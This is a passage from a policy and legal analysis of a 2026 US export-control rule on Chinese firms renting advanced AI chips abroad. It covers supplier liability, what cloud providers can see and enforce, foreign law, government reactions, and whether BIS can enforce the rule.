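If the reports about Tencent are right, the Osaka data centre would fall on the wrong side of BIS's line, and so might many others in Southeast Asia. A supplier that knew who the main tenant would be can't defend itself by saying it thought the sale was lawful, because the test is whether it knew the facts. BIS generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still seek one for even the earliest shipments until late 2028. If the original shipment broke the rules, General Prohibition Ten would also forbid anyone who knows of the violation to repair or use the chips. In May 2026 BIS assured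 genuine data centre operators that they could keep using their chips, but only if they otherwise complied with the EAR, and an operator with a majority Chinese tenant can't be sure that it did.

American courts have refused to uphold penalties based on a reading of a regulation that a company could not reasonably have foreseen. An official opinion from 2009 would give a supplier a strong defence of this kind, at least for sales before November 2026. But to use it, the supplier would have to fight the agency that licenses its exports. A supplier that reported itself might get a lower penalty, but it would have to accept that it had committed a violation. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before self-reporting.

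## Does control of goods carry over to rented computing?

BIS announced the November rule as a way of bringing controls on remote access into line with controls on shipping chips. That comparison assumes that instruments developed for lathes and turbines also suit computing power. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The harm comes from using an item, whoever owns it.
2. The supplier can find out how a customer uses it.
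3. The supplier can act on what it finds out.
4. A customer turned away by one supplier cannot easily find another.

Controls on goods have never fully met all four conditions. A distributor that sells bearings by mail order learns almost nothing about how they are used, and Russia now buys its machine tools from China. Rented computing should therefore be judged by whether it meets the conditions better or worse than goods do.

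### Using a chip and owning one

A factory can make the same missile part on a rented lathe as on one it owns, and a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on purchased ones. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the agency's concerns, including better weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. All of these take computing power, which people can get without owning chips.

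An owner can take a chip apart to study it, resell it, or keep running it through a war or an embargo, while a tenant loses access when the contract ends. Renting is therefore somewhat less dangerous than buying, which could justify a lighter control. BIS does control rentals more lightly. It reviews them case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to most advanced chips bought by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

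The comparison with lathes is weaker on the question of purpose, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Section 744.24 is called an end-use control, but it mostly avoids this problem by basing its restrictions on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. Use matters only for the exemption for recommender systems.

### What a cloud provider can see

Unlike a lathe maker, which can't observe its machine after delivery, a cloud provider runs the machine for as long as the customer uses it. The provider therefore knows much more about how the machine is used, though not everything that matters.

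| | What the provider has | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Contract, company registration, billing address | Good for the company that signs, poor for whoever stands behind it |
| Payment | Bank, payer, currency | Useful if a third party pays |
| Scale | Number of chips and how they are connected | Exact |
| Duration | Hours used, and when | Exact |
| Purpose | The customer's own description | Hard to check |
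| Real beneficiary | Ownership papers, if the customer hands them over | Poor, especially after the customer has downloaded its results |

Megaspeed illustrates the last row. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the company was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, enough to power roughly 50,000 H100s before accounting for cooling. Bridge's tenant would have been a Singaporean company with a Singaporean registered owner. Megaspeed denies the allegations against it, but if they are true, its identity papers would have been accurate but misleading.

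The building, the servers and the rental service may also belong to three different companies, and only the one renting out computing time deals with the user directly. BIS puts the duty to get a licence on the data centre's owner or operator "or other party making the transfer". This wording covers all three companies but leaves them to work out which of them should question the user.

Providers can learn something about a job's purpose without reading the customer's data. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can estimate how much computing a job used and what type of job it was, largely from information they already have. Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training a large model from answering users' questions. Training typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. Answering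 questions takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the users' day.

Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training looks like ordinary use. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that training spread over several sites could make large runs harder to detect and stop, though they think export controls remain relevant.

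Distinguishing training from other work is of limited help because § 744.24 covers both. Applying the exemption for recommender systems requires distinguishing them from other systems, such as chatbots. A video site also trains its recommender, often on the same kind of chips, and traffic patterns probably can't show which type of system a training run will produce.

The second premise therefore holds for the customer's identity, except where front companies are used, and for the quantity of computing, but not for its purpose. BIS has written a rule that relies mainly on facts a provider can see. As a result, it also covers harmless customers, such as the Shenzhen retailer with a large shopping assistant.

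### Ending a rental

Rented computing meets the third premise better than goods do. Siemens could not get its turbines back from Crimea, and a ban on spare parts takes years to disable a fleet of machines. A cloud provider can close an account within hours, and the customer then loses all the computing power it rented from that provider.

In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. The rule did not yet exist. No official had to recover a chip or visit a site, and Oracle can rent the same chips to another customer.

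A company whose account is closed keeps any trained model it has already downloaded, just as a factory keeps the parts it made before its lathe stopped. Discovering misuse early therefore matters as much for rented computing as it does for goods checked by visits after delivery.

The provider also holds the power to end a rental, and Washington can only put pressure on it. Oracle is an American company with many other customers, but DayOne, which runs the two largest data centre sites in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. DayOne therefore has strong reasons to accept that customer's explanations. The threat of losing future chips gives a provider a reason to be stricter, but it matters less to a landlord than to a company that has to replace its own servers every few years. A provider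 that breaks a lease may be sued, and possibly penalised under China's 2026 decrees on foreign sanctions.

### Where else a customer could go

Lathes come from Japan, Germany, Taiwan, China and elsewhere, so a buyer refused in one country can try another. Advanced AI chips come almost entirely from American designers, and the EAR also cover advanced chips that foreign companies make with American technology. A customer who moves from an American cloud company to a Malaysian or French one therefore remains within § 744.24, as long as the chips are Nvidia's.

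Chinese chips are the main alternative. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On paper, a 910C has about four-fifths of the processing power of an H100, so 600,000 would equal roughly 470,000 H100s. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach General Prohibition Ten, because it believes Huawei obtained them in violation of the EAR. The warning has little effect inside China, but it discourages data centres elsewhere from offering Ascend chips.

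ChinaTalk puts the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad at about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, well over twice that planned output. It estimates that rentals make up about a fifth of all Chinese computing power. Their share of the computing power suited to training leading models is higher, at about a third, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk calls them illustrative, and in April it put the share of the total at more than a third. The earlier figure of 670,000 that IAPS used is a little over half of the 1.2 million.

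Indirect evidence also suggests that Chinese developers prefer American chips. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could only rent or smuggle. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to licence records published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

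The main dispute about the fourth premise is whether controls speed up Chinese chip-making. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had energized Chinese companies and brought them government support. On this view, each customer refused under the controls buys from Huawei instead, helping to pay for its next chip and write software for it. The other side points out that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the controls, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money.

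The two positions differ over what holds Huawei back. If it lacks customers, stopping rentals helps it. If it lacks factory capacity, more orders mostly lead to longer queues and higher prices, and the limits on chip-making machines determine how quickly output grows. The near-term evidence favours the second account, since Huawei seems able to sell everything it makes. Over ten years, the extra revenue and the larger number of programmers used to Huawei's software could matter more, though nobody has shown how large that effect is.

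### The law in the EU, the UK and Japan

None of the three systems has a general licence requirement for renting out computing power. American jurisdiction follows chips abroad, so other countries' laws matter mainly for chips outside that jurisdiction and for whether foreign authorities will help.

Under Regulation 2021/821, an export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, or making it available in electronic form to people outside. Computing power is neither software nor technology. The definition of technical assistance is broader, because it ends with "any other technical service". An authority could argue that renting listed chips to an arms maker in an embargoed country is such a service, but that would stretch a provision written with engineers and advisers in mind.

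The EU controls rented computing directly through sanctions. Its nineteenth package against Russia, adopted on 23 October 2025, bans EU companies from providing AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. No similar ban applies to China.

British law resembles the EU regulation. The Export Control Order 2008 covers electronic transfers of software and technology, and technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction. A British data centre that rents processors to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work does not transfer software or technology.

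Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers transactions that provide controlled technology, including programs, to foreigners. METI's notice on such transactions defines providing technology as putting it in a state where somebody else can use it. Under that definition, letting a foreign customer run a controlled program online can need a licence even if the customer never downloads it, which is stricter than the view BIS took in 2014. A customer that rents bare chips and brings its own software receives no program, so Tencent's reported rental near Osaka probably needed no Japanese licence.

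### What American law still leaves out

A Chinese company can rent chips in a data centre in the United States without coming under § 744.24. National Law Review attributes this to the rule's references to foreign data centres and to the definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. The weapons clauses and Treasury sanctions still apply. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address the omission, but an export rule is poorly suited to chips that have never been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would work better because it would cover a user in Shanghai wherever the chips are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs, but the rule was unfinished when the administration changed a year later.

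American cloud companies would also be the easiest providers to supervise, because they are within reach of American courts and most have large compliance departments. Yet the law is stricter for operators in Johor than for those in Virginia.

The limit of 12 million TPP rules out training a leading model, and ChinaTalk considers it low enough to catch large deployments of finished models as well. Smaller models and specialised military systems can stay below it, since they often need far less computing power. The weapons and military intelligence clauses still apply to these uses, but only if the provider knows the purpose, which is what it is least likely to know. A much lower threshold would bring in universities and small start-ups without giving the provider any more information about them.

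A customer can use a finished model online by sending questions and receiving answers, and needs no chips of its own. The repealed entry for model weights would not have covered this kind of access, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic did. IAPS points out that the letter was based on the controls on military intelligence users and set no technical thresholds, so it offers no general definition of a controlled model.

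Two of the premises hold better for finished models than for rented chips. The company that runs the model processes every question, so it can often judge the purpose, and it can close an account at once. Some developers already restrict access under their own policies. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. The fourth premise is much weaker, because anyone can download capable open models, many of them Chinese.

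### Reactions from governments and companies

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The ministry promised "necessary measures" without naming any. The rule came out the week President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

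Singapore objected politely to the rule. According to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), its ministries said they were studying it and did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. He added that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1 percent of the chips were used there.

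Given those figures, the offer has limited value. Singapore tracks the chips in its own data centres and can show them to American officials, but the chips that its companies buy for use elsewhere are a harder problem. By Singapore's account, cooperation has also been one-sided. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said her government had received very little help from Super Micro in the Megaspeed inquiry and had told its American counterparts so.

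Malaysia has more at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect the rule to slow the sector. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, although he said it was unclear how the rule would affect their financing.

Companies in the region also face a competitive disadvantage. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a market in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, because Washington can punish American companies more easily. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage in countries whose governments Washington needs to help enforce the rules.

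In response to the foundry provisions, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments of chips designed by companies such as ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Morrison Foerster advised clients to send BIS comments on the 12 million threshold and on how linked data centres count towards it.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step towards closing loopholes.

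### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

Some doubts concern BIS's willingness to enforce the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. An agency may put less effort into enforcing a rule that other departments wrote for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that the decision had been Commerce's. ChinaTalk calls the rule a landmark but considers its enforcement "up in the air", partly because, a week later, Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back.

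BIS may also lack the capacity to administer and enforce the rule. It had only 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026, and it has become slower at processing licences. It expects the rule to add only about a hundred applications a year, and it has not said what it will weigh when it reviews them.

Overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants is easier to police than lathes because most of it is in a few places. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large data centres, and about 94 percent of such computing power in its count is at three sites in Johor. Two are DayOne's and one is Bridge's. BIS could visit all three in a week if Malaysia agreed. The count would miss smaller or better hidden sites, so the real concentration is probably lower.

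The recommender exemption could undo much of this. Chris McGuire, an analyst quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that a broad reading would make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". If ByteDance is DayOne's main customer, it has real recommender systems to cite, and inspectors at the site would see only that the chips were running.

In the newsletter's model, each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing that the rule stops puts China's computing power for leading models a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. If the rule legally covers 95 percent of rentals, BIS licenses a fifth of those, and 30 percent of the rest continue through fronts, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53 percent, for a delay of nearly six months. If the recommender exemption also removed two-fifths of the covered rentals, BIS still licensed a fifth of the remainder, and half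 of the rest leaked, the rule would stop about 23 percent, for a delay of some two and a half months. These shares are invented to illustrate how much the delay depends on decisions that BIS has yet to make.

China could also use trade talks to ask for the rule's suspension, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. How BIS treats data centres that miss the February 2027 deadline for existing services will be an early sign of its intentions.
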